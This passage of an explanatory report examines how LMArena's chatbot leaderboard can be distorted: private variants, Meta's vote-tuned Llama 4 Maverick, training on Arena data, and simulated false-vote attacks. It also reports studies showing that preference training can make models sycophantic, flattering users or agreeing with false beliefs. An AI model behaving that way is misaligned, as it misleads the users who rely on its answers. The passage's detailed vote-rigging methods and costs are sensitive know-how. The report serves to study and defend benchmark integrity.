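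| Warning label | "Provisional" if more than 10 variants were in parallel testing, until the model has 2,000 fresh votes | "Preliminary" after any anonymous testing, until the model has "enough" fresh votes |
| Retired models | Public list from June 2025 | Public list |
| Votes released to the public | All votes behind the ranking, from July 2025 | A portion of the data |

The newer policy also covers models that enter the ranking shortly before their public release. The provider must confirm in writing that the version on Arena is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if the two differ. The April version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) already included this rule and also mentioned showing new and leading models more often. By October the policy described sampling as typically uniform, with unspecified adjustments for leaderboard integrity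 and user experience. Private variants can still appear in up to 80% of battles, always against a public model.

Singh and colleagues called five changes urgent, and Arena has fully adopted one of them, a public list of retired models. It has not set a fixed limit on private variants (they suggested three at a time), required providers to publish every variant's score, or committed to retiring equal shares of open and proprietary models. Under its stated policy, Arena samples models more evenly than before, but it does not follow the rule they wanted, which favours the pairs whose results are least certain.

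The wider use of warning labels is an improvement because it covers a provider that tested two variants as well as one that tested 20. LMArena could go further and count only votes cast after release, which would immediately remove the luck from the scores. It is able to do this, since in July 2026 it recomputed Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from July 1 onwards, though it gave no reason for the change.

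The lower minimum number of votes, by contrast, increases the inflation from choosing the best variant. After 1,000 votes the standard error is about 11 points, so the best of ten identical variants would enter the ranking about 17 points too high on average. The policy doesn't require anyone to publish how many variants a provider tested, so readers can't tell whether luck in choosing the variant added 0 or 20 points to a preliminary score.

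## What tuning a model for votes does to its rank and its knowledge

A provider may gain more by training a model to give the kind of answers voters like than by testing several private variants, which only lets it choose among models it has already built. Meta entered such a model on Arena in April 2025 but released a different version to the public, and Arena later ranked both.

### Llama 4 Maverick

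Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on April 5, 2025. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) reported an Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of the model. That score put Maverick in second place, below Gemini 2.5 Pro and above GPT-4o.

The version of Maverick that people could download differed from the one on Arena, which Meta described in small print as "optimized for conversationality", according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). Simon Willison, an outside developer, told The Verge that the Arena score was "completely worthless" to him because he couldn't use the model that had received it.

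Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel replied that the company experimented with "all types of custom variants" and that this one also did well on the leaderboard. Arena's rules did not explicitly forbid the practice, but Arena said Meta should have made clearer that the model was customised to suit human preferences. In the same statement, which Willison (2025) quoted on April 8, Arena said it was releasing more than 2,000 of the model's battles and adding the public version to the ranking. It also promised to change its policy, and providers must now confirm that the version on Arena is the one they will release.

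The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the battles contained long, heavily formatted answers with many emojis. Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark* expresses bafflement that voters kept preferring answers that were often wrong and too wordy. This was one reader's impression after reading through the battles, without a count.

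By April 12, the public version ranked 32nd on the leaderboard. Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta's Maverick model* noted that it was behind older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It did better on tests that don't use votes. Artificial Analysis initially gave it 49 points on an index of seven tests, one point below GPT-4o and ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of the 101 models Epoch was tracking at the time. These lists cover different models, so the places aren't directly comparable, but second place looks too high for the public version.

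If both versions came from the same pre-trained model, as Meta's descriptions suggest, they had nearly the same stored knowledge but ranked 30 places apart. Outsiders can't check this by comparing the two on factual questions, or find out how their training differed, because Meta did not release the experimental version. Interconnects' *Llama 4* called that decision a major slight to Meta's community.

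Style control, which at the time adjusted for length and Markdown, moved the experimental version only from second to fifth. Much of the experimental version's advantage over the public one therefore probably came from something else. Voters may have liked its emojis and chatty tone, or it may have given better answers.

A rumour also spread that Meta had trained Llama 4 on test questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, denied it and said the uneven quality users had reported came from early problems with running the models. In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the "results were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* reported him as saying that the team had used different models for different benchmarks and that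 Mark Zuckerberg "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved". LeCun was starting his own company and openly criticised Meta, but his account fits what Meta had disclosed in small print. It doesn't contradict Al-Dahle's denial, because a company can pick a different variant for each test without training any of them on the questions.

### Who sees what voters ask

A company can tune a model for Arena more easily if it knows what Arena's visitors ask. A provider that runs its own model receives every prompt Arena sends it. If another company hosts the model, the developer can request only 20% of the data from its battles, according to Singh and colleagues. They estimate that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8% of all Arena data, 68 times as much as the Allen Institute for AI, Stanford, Princeton and Berkeley combined. Entering more variants of a model also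 brings in more data. Cohere collected 5.9% of prompts with one variant on the site and 19.4% with three.

Some of those prompts come up again, although Chiang and colleagues had argued that a constant supply of new questions protects Arena from companies that train on the test. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-exchange conversations that Arena had sent to Cohere between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing duplicates cut the number of prompts by 20% on average. Fewer prompts recurred from one month to the next. Of the December 2024 prompts, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January, or 9% counting very similar ones.

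Memorising old prompts would help a provider only a little. If 9% of next month's prompts are repeats, and practice raises a model's win rate on them from 50% to 60%, its overall win rate rises to 50.9%, a gain of about six Arena points. That could still change the order of two closely ranked models.

Knowing the general mix of prompts probably helps a provider more. Russian made up 1% of prompts in April 2023 and 15.7% in December 2024, so a provider that noticed the trend could have trained its next model on more Russian. The mix also differs from what a business might need. One set of 33,000 Arena conversations included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer.

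Arena has since made more of this information public, including a set of 140,000 conversations that lets outsiders study recent prompts too. But a provider that runs its own model still sees prompts as they arrive, while everyone else has to wait for a release.

### Training on Arena data

To measure how much such data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model. Arena battles supplied none of the first copy's training examples, 30% of the second's and 70% of the third's. The rest were Cohere's own examples of instruction following, multilingual tasks, mathematics and coding. All three copies received the same amount of training, 1,300 steps with 128 examples per step.

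Singh and colleagues then tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult English prompts that Arena's team selected from real conversations. An LLM judge, GPT-4o, compared each answer with one from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a Meta model of similar size. They also tested the copies on MMLU, the multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning.

| Share of training examples from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
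|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper's headline gain of 112% is relative, an increase from 23.5% to 49.9%. On Arena's scale, that would take the Cohere model from about 205 points behind Llama to level with it.

Arena objected that the experiment is not evidence about its leaderboard, because ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an LLM judge instead of human votes. Singh and colleagues had defended the test by citing a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard results and Arena rankings. That correlation was measured across different models, and it may not hold for a model trained for this kind of prompt. The judge may also prefer answers that resemble its own. If the Arena examples included answers from OpenAI's models, training on them would have made Cohere's model sound more like the judge, GPT-4o.

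Arena is right that the experiment can't show how many points a provider would gain with voters. Singh and colleagues consider their estimate conservative, because they didn't try to optimise the training and some companies may have five to ten times as much Arena data. But their model started from a low win rate, and a leading lab's model that already handles such prompts well has less room to improve.

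The ArenaHard gain is still too large to be chance. With 500 prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, and the first and last differ by 26. With the same base model and the same amount of training, adding Arena data produced answers that won far more of the judged comparisons, while the MMLU score barely changed. The 30% copy lost 2.1 points on MMLU, but the 70% copy lost only 0.6, so the scores don't fall steadily as the share of Arena data grows.

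Singh and colleagues take the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the gains are specific to Arena and may reflect overfitting, or learning the quirks of one test instead of a general skill. But the scores would also stay flat if Arena data had made the model better at answering people's requests, because MMLU barely tests that skill. Testing the model on real prompts from another chatbot service would be a better check. If the gain disappeared there, the model would have learned Arena's quirks.

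### Models that imitated ChatGPT

Researchers had seen ratings and factual recall diverge two years earlier. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers, mostly from conversations that users had posted online. Many developers were doing the same at the time, including those of Vicuna-13B, which came first in Arena's earliest ranking.

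About 70 crowdworkers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But the imitation model did worse than ChatGPT, which scored 31, on Natural Questions, a test built from factual questions that people had typed into Google.

| Training | 7-billion-parameter model | 13-billion-parameter model |
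|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 17 | 20 |
| ChatGPT's answers to all kinds of prompts | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT's answers to short factual questions | 22 | 27 |

The imitation models had picked up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the original model also gave a list 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained imitation did so 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT was a list 83% of the time. The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, an imitation model explained a machine-learning method as confidently and clearly organised as ChatGPT did, but got everything wrong.

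The drops on Natural Questions probably exaggerate how much knowledge the models lost. The test counts only exact matches, so a model that has learned to reply in full sentences can lose credit for a fact it still knows. Gudibande and colleagues attribute such declines to a mismatch between conversational training and the tests. There is stronger evidence that the training added little knowledge, since scores did not improve on any of their three tests of academic subjects, factual recall and programming. Larger base models did score higher, and raters also preferred them.

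### What late training changes

Companies train a chat model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in text, more than 30 trillion tokens of it for Llama 4. It gains most of its factual knowledge in this stage, and its size limits how much it can hold. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. For Llama 4 Maverick, Meta fine-tuned the model briefly on example answers, then used reinforcement learning, and finished with a short round of training on preferences between answers.

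Gudibande and colleagues' imitation data was about a thousandth the size of a model's pre-training data. They describe fine-tuning as a way to teach a model to use knowledge it already has. They also warn that training on example answers with facts the model hasn't learned can teach it to guess.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) looked for this pattern inside two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The researchers gave a model a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and recorded its internal state at every layer and word. Then they gave it a false statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and swapped in the recorded states one at a time. If a swap moved the model's output from "false" toward "true", that location helped store the fact.

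Across seven sets of statements, Llama's maps of these locations before and after post-training had a correlation of at least 0.98. The internal pattern that separated true statements from false ones was also very similar before and after, but the pattern that determined whether the model refused harmful requests was different. Refusing, like admitting ignorance, depends on how the model responds and not only on what it knows.

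These results cover only simple statements and fairly small models, and the method locates facts without counting them. Du and colleagues also found that post-training created some new representations of knowledge. Their evidence fits the idea that late training mainly changes how a model uses its knowledge, but it doesn't prove that no facts are added or lost.

An instruction can change a model's behaviour without changing its parameters, and so its stored knowledge. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them even when they are wrong. An instruction to prioritise accuracy made all eight less sycophantic, but seven also became significantly worse at giving emotional support when it was appropriate. A provider that made its model more accurate in this way might therefore lose votes.

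Training can also change how readily a model guesses, which can affect votes even if its knowledge stays the same. The two models with equal knowledge described earlier differed on the 20% of questions they only vaguely remembered. One guessed and got half of them right, while the other declined to answer. Suppose voters prefer the guess in 90% of battles when it is right and in 60% when it is wrong, because they often can't tell that it is wrong. The guesser then wins 15 of every 20 of these battles. If the two models split the rest evenly, the guesser wins 55% overall, a lead of 35 Arena points, even though it answers 10% of the questions wrongly and the other model answers none wrongly. Few Arena prompts ask for facts that obscure, so the real effect would be smaller.

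### Preference training and factual errors

Preference training can strengthen such habits because its standard form has no separate measure of truth. One common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses pairs of answers in which a person or an LLM judge has preferred one. If W is the preferred answer and L the other, training increases

log(new probability of W / old probability of W) − log(new probability of L / old probability of L)

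DPO feeds this quantity into the same Bradley-Terry curve that Arena uses for its scores. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the capital of Australia. One answer says Sydney, "its largest and most iconic city", and the other just says Canberra. If the rater picks the more polished Sydney answer, DPO makes that false answer more likely relative to the true one.

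Chaduvula and colleagues trained seven open models, which had already been through some post-training, on preferences from people and LLM judges. They also tried a modified method that swapped the two answers whenever a rater had preferred a false one to a true one, and gave extra weight to pairs in which only one answer was true. GPT-4o-mini then scored new answers from 0 to 10 for factual reliability. The table shows the share that scored below 5.

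| Model | Before | Standard DPO | DPO with factual labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

Standard DPO increased errors in five models and reduced them in two. Chaduvula and colleagues emphasise the increases, but the average share of unreliable answers across all seven models rose only from 22.0% to 22.1%. It fell to 11.6% with the new method, which uses factual labels. The same AI model supplied those labels and judged the results, which may exaggerate the improvement. However, Qwen2.5-14B also improved from 50.0% to 58.5% on TruthfulQA, a separate multiple-choice test of common misconceptions.

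The theory in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) may help explain why the direction varies. The paper proves that preference training increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are more common among a model's highly rated answers than among all its answers. Suppose a user's question contains a false assumption, and 40 of the model's 100 answers go along with it. Training that favours the 50 highest-rated answers will make the model more sycophantic if 30 of those 50 go along with the assumption, and less sycophantic if only 10 do. The same reasoning applies to other errors, so the effect depends on how raters judge them and on which errors the model tends to make.

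Preference training may also get too much of the blame for sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. The preference stage increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Fine-tuning on example answers had already brought the models to at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after preference training.

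One measure tested whether models would abandon correct answers to mathematical and medical questions when a user disagreed. The preference stage reduced how often they did so from 53.4% to 48.0% in SmolLM3 and from 50.9% to 45.1% in Tülu 3, but increased it from 60.5% to 63.8% in OLMo 3. A provider that trained specifically for Arena votes might get a different result, because it would choose the examples and rewards for that purpose.

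*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that models tuned to sound warm were more likely to give wrong answers, especially when the user had stated a false belief. Nobody has shown that the experimental Maverick had this problem, but a provider that makes its model warmer to win votes risks making it less accurate.

### When tuning makes a model more useful

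Training that adds no knowledge can still improve a model. Before fine-tuning, the models that Gudibande and colleagues used often failed to follow instructions. Afterwards, they stayed on task and produced less toxic text. Voters have good reason to reward these changes, which benefit someone who wants help with a letter even if they add nothing to the model's knowledge of history.

Real prompts can also expose weaknesses that a company's own tests miss. If a provider improves its model's Russian because many Arena visitors write in Russian, it will gain votes, and its Russian-speaking customers will get a better model. Singh and colleagues' experiment is consistent with this kind of improvement, since ArenaHard consists of demanding requests from real users.

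Tuning can also improve factual answers, as it did when Chandna and colleagues repeated the training on Arena votes with complete stories. In the ChatGPT study, training on 6,000 short factual questions raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score on Natural Questions from 20 to 27. Some of that gain may have come from new facts in ChatGPT's answers, but 6,000 questions can cover only a small part of the facts tested, so most of it probably came from the model getting better at stating facts it had already learned.

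Arena votes reward this kind of improvement less than questions with known answers do. Fradkin and colleagues found that voters react strongly to glaring errors but only weakly to small ones. A model trained on these votes can therefore gain more by writing a longer answer than by correcting a minor mistake.

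## How few votes can change a ranking

A provider needs its own model to raise a rank by tuning or private testing, but an outsider could try to change the votes instead. In simulations without safeguards, between a few hundred and a few thousand false votes reordered the top of Arena's leaderboard. A ranking can also be statistically fragile when nobody has tampered with it. Other researchers found that removing two of 57,477 votes changed which model came first.

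### What a false vote could be worth

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, point out that rankings affect which models people use, how much publicity a company gets, whether investors fund it and, in the end, its revenue. A company's staff or fans therefore have a reason to vote for its models, and its competitors have a reason to vote against them.

People can also bet on the ranking. The exchanges Polymarket and Kalshi run monthly contracts that pay out according to which company or model is first on Arena's text leaderboard, with style control off. Struct's *will google have the top ai model on august 31* lists 3,554 traders for a single contract in 2025. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) puts Polymarket's trading volume at $36.3 million for December 2025 and $4.2 million for October 2026. Its monthly figures total about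 $202 million over 15 months, though the site carries promotions for such exchanges. Volume counts the same stake each time it changes hands, so a cheat could win only a small part of these sums.

Each contract depends on the ranking at one moment, such as noon Eastern time on the last day of the month, so a brief lead of a fraction of a point can be enough to win. Leads are often small. In a September 2026 list from IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), Claude Fable 5 had 1507 ± 5 points and Claude Opus 4.6 had 1505 ± 4. The top three were all Anthropic models, so changing their order would matter for bets on a model at Kalshi but not for bets on a company at Polymarket.

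Bettors seem to manipulate outcomes when they can. According to CryptoNexa's *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design* (2026), researchers examined about 16,000 five-minute bets on the price of bitcoin. They found bursts of bitcoin trading in the last seconds before the bets settled, and estimated that this moved $1.28 million from ordinary participants to more sophisticated traders. Bettors who cast false votes on a leaderboard would have a similar motive, though they would use a different method.

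People can also profit without manipulating votes. Drew reports in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* that four accounts made over $13,000 by betting that OpenAI would release a new model by December 13, 2025. Someone who knew how a private variant was scoring on Arena could profit from similar bets.

### Simulated attacks

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed simulation. Anastasios Angelopoulos, now Arena's chief executive, co-wrote the paper, and the team told Arena about the problem in August 2024, before publishing.

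Arena hides the models' names, but simple software could tell from the wording, with more than 95% accuracy, whether an answer came from a particular model. Cho and Kim (2026), in *InterPol*, have since identified models reliably even among closely matched rivals, so a leaderboard can't assume that hiding names keeps voters from knowing which model they are voting for.

Huang, Nasr and colleagues added false votes to an offline copy of the leaderboard, built on 1.7 million real votes, and counted how many it took to change a model's rank.

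| Model | Change in rank | False votes | Battles entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1st to 2nd | 557 | 35,000 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental) | 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| LLaMA-13B | 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The numbers in the last column are much larger because the attacker has to wait for the target model to appear. If about 130 models are sampled evenly, each appears in roughly one battle in 65. New models appear more often. One Google model appeared in 34% of battles on its busiest day, and at that rate an attacker would need about 2,000 battles to cast 696 votes.

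The number of votes a model has received matters more here than the total for the whole site. Against evenly matched opponents, and ignoring ties, m extra wins raise the score of a model with n votes by roughly

350 × m/n points

as long as m is much smaller than n. A hundred false wins would add only about 1.3 points to a model with 27,000 votes, as Claude Fable 5 had in September. They would add more than 30 points to a model with 1,000 votes, the minimum Arena now requires for a ranking. A new model is therefore both easier to find in battles and easier to move.

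Fleisig and colleagues simulated a wider range of vote-rigging methods on just over 100,000 released votes covering 55 models. They added as many as 10,000 false votes, about 10% of the total. Some models rose by up to 20 places, and 23 of the 55 rose by more than ten. Gains of two or three places often took fewer than 2,000 false votes. False votes in battles between two other models also helped a model rise, because its rank depends on its rivals' scores.

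Some of the methods Fleisig and colleagues used didn't require false votes. Asking the kinds of question that suited a model, and then voting for the better answer, also raised its rank. When they combined their methods, the largest gain was 45 places. A group of enthusiasts who all wrote in one language could unintentionally have a similar effect, though probably a much smaller one.

These gains are probably larger than an attacker could get on the live site with the same number of votes. The models in Fleisig and colleagues' data averaged fewer than 4,000 votes each, while the top two in the September list had 27,189 and 72,099. Fleisig and colleagues did not test a live ranking.

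### What defences can do

Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimated that attacking a leaderboard with no defences would cost about $440, nearly all of it for building the software that recognises the target model. Arena already had some protection, including bot detection and limits on how much each user could vote. The researchers worked with Arena on further measures, such as logins and stronger checks that a visitor is human. Logins and voting limits raise the cost because an attacker needs many accounts.

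Another possible defence is to reject or discount prompts that someone has used before. An attacker would then have to prepare a new prompt for every battle, at an estimated $2.20 each. Moving the second-placed model to first took 45,000 battles in the simulation, so the cost would rise from $440 to about $99,000. This would deter a fan, but perhaps not a company or someone with a large bet. It would also do less to stop a provider, which can recognise its own model's answers more easily than outsiders.

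Arena can also look for accounts whose votes differ from the usual pattern. In the simulations, this caught attackers who voted at random in battles that didn't involve their target, but not those who followed the public ranking in such battles. Publishing slightly altered scores also exposed the second group, because their votes matched the altered ranking rather than the real one. However, this would make the published ranking less accurate for everyone else. Huang, Nasr and colleagues accept that hardly any defence could stop an attacker who could afford to hire many real people to vote.

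### Evidence of real attacks

Arena stated in Huang, Nasr and colleagues' paper, first released in January 2025, that it knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard. No case of outsiders changing a rank with false votes appears to have been documented since then. This is weak reassurance, because successful fraud might leave no public trace, and Arena, which is best placed to find it, has a commercial interest in the ranking's reputation.

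However, *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) reports a test of automated voting on the live site. On October 13, 2024, a program submitted 100 prompts and voted on the answers, passing both of the site's bot checks. The researchers had it cast only tie votes to avoid contaminating the data, so the test doesn't show whether Arena would later have detected and discarded a large number of one-sided votes.

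### Careless votes

Zhao and colleagues also studied votes from people who don't care about the result. They took a set of about 57,000 votes on 64 models that Arena had released, and replaced some of the votes with random ones. They tracked three models:

| Model | Original rank | 5% random votes | 10% random votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Llama 2 13B | 39 | 41 | 34 |
| Mistral 7B | 36 | 38 | 41 |

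When 10% of the votes were random, two of the three models moved five places, but in opposite directions. Llama 2 13B fell at 5% before rising at 10%. Chance would produce shifts like these where many models have similar scores. The models in this set averaged only about 1,800 votes each, which gives a margin of error of around 16 points either way, so small changes in the votes could easily reorder neighbouring models.

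Careless votes are hard to remove because careful people also disagree. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science students to compare answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students had clear instructions and unlimited time, but their agreement ranged from −0.12 to 0.27 on a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. A site that discarded every vote that differed from the majority would lose many honest opinions.

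Careless voting does more damage when it consistently favours particular models. In March 2026 Arena began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles. When it started counting these votes in May, it reported that voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. The first bias merely adds noise as long as each model appears on the left equally often, but the second helps companies whose models people already use. Arena now estimates both effects and removes them from the scores, just as style control removes the effect of length. It can do this because it records which answer was on the left and which company's model came before, but it has no such record of whether a voter was paying attention.

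### When two votes decide first place

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) used the same 57,477 votes to test how much the ranking depended on individual votes. There are 1.65 billion ways to remove just two votes, so checking every combination would take far too long. Instead, they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and recalculated the scores to confirm the result.

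Removing two votes was enough to swap the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. In both votes, the version originally ranked second had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. Such upsets have an unusually large effect because they are unlikely under the Bradley-Terry model. Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, suggested in MIT's *Study* (2026) that perhaps the voters "mis-clicked or weren't paying attention", though nobody can know.

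The result mainly shows how close the two versions of GPT-4 were. If a model has 4,000 votes, removing two upset losses raises its score by only about half a point, so the two versions must have been almost exactly tied, well within the margin of error.

Other rankings needed more removals:

| Ranking | Judges | Removals that changed first place | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, text | Visitors | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
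| NBA basketball | Game results | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Arena, text | LLM judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Arena, images | Visitors | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Arena, web development | Visitors | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | Visitors | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | LLM judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

MT-bench, a set of 80 questions, was by far the most robust of the language-model rankings. Huang, Shen and colleagues think this is probably because it used expert judges and better-designed questions. That may be part of the reason, but MT-bench also compared only six models, which makes a large gap between the top two more likely. A close contest for first place can make any ranking fragile, even if the data are good. In the basketball data, removing 17 games out of more than 100,000 changed the top team, although games have clear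 winners and there are no voters to click the wrong button.

### Removing, adding and reversing votes

*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) extended this test to reversing and adding votes, across seven sets of comparisons that included basketball and tennis results. In the set of 57,477 Arena votes, reversing three votes, removing five or adding nine was enough to change the top model.

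Huang, Shen and colleagues needed to remove only two votes from the same data. The difference was much larger for the web development votes, where they removed 18 and the later study removed 179. The studies may have treated ties differently. Neither method tries every combination of votes, so each figure shows that removing a set of that size can change the result, but a smaller set might also be enough.

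The ranking was much harder to change when Oyarhoseini and colleagues took margins of error into account. They counted a swap only if the lower model's whole confidence interval ended up above the other model's. Across the datasets, this took about 13 times as many changes on average. Swapping the models in 22nd and 23rd place in the Arena data took 12 reversed votes instead of one.

Twelve reversals is still very few, but the number is probably that low because at least one of these two models had few votes. Reversing a vote has twice the effect of adding one, so it moves a model with n votes by about 700/n points. The margin of error is about 680/√n points. Moving a model by its margin of error therefore takes roughly √n reversals, which is 12 for a model with 144 votes and about 165 for one with 27,000.

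Mis-clicks are also very unlikely to hit the votes that matter, so they are much less of a threat to the ranking than someone who knows which votes to target. Thirty randomly chosen changes left the order of the 64 models almost untouched, while thirty reversals chosen for maximum effect swapped the order of about 15 of the 2,016 pairs.

Removing a whole model had a larger effect. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues deleted the most influential model in the Arena data and its 6% of the votes, 28 other models changed rank, one by ten places. Singh and colleagues had shown this effect of retiring models only in a simulation.

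Suppose, for example, that model A wins 70% of its battles with model C and 55% with model D, while model B wins 55% against C and 70% against D. A and B are tied. If Arena retires D and drops its votes, A ranks above B, although neither model has changed. Adding extra copies of C would also favour A. Fleisig and colleagues simulated such additions and found that they usually raised the favoured model by one to seven places, and at most by 15.

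### Scores and head-to-head results between related models

Neighbours in the ranking often come from the same family, like the two versions of GPT-4 that swapped places. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.8 million votes on 129 models, from April 2023 to August 2024, and found that Arena scores are systematically misleading about how such models compare.

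Llama 3 70B, for example, won 64.7% of its 7,797 battles with the smaller Llama 3 8B, leaving out ties. Their results against other models implied a win rate of only 60.3%. These rates correspond to leads of about 105 and 73 Arena points.

Bakshi and colleagues measured this by adding a multiplier, k, to the usual formula:

log-odds that A beats B = k × (a − b)/174

For unrelated models, k is 1. It was 1.37 for versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes from the same generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same company. A k of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57%, and one of 70% to 76%.

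The likely reason is that related models have many of the same habits. When two models differ in tone, layout and approach, individual taste affects the vote and makes the result less predictable. When their answers are alike in these respects, voters decide on the few remaining differences, and the better model wins more consistently. If ρ is the correlation between voters' reactions to the two models, and reactions to unrelated models are uncorrelated, then

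k = 1/√(1 − ρ)

A multiplier of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of 0.47. Related versions also tied more often than unrelated models (in 44% of battles compared with 35%), presumably because voters often couldn't tell the versions apart.

Counting a tie as half a win for each side, as Arena does, shrinks the effect, lowering the multiplier for versions from 1.37 to 1.19. A newer set of votes from 2025 showed an effect in the same direction but was too small to be conclusive on its own. Correcting for the effect hardly changed the order of the leaderboard, so the effect doesn't give providers an easy way to gain places. It matters more to someone deciding whether to switch to a new version of a model they already use. Based on ordinary scores, Yi-Large-Preview had a 55% chance of beating Yi-Large, but it won 65% of their 229 battles that didn't end in a tie.
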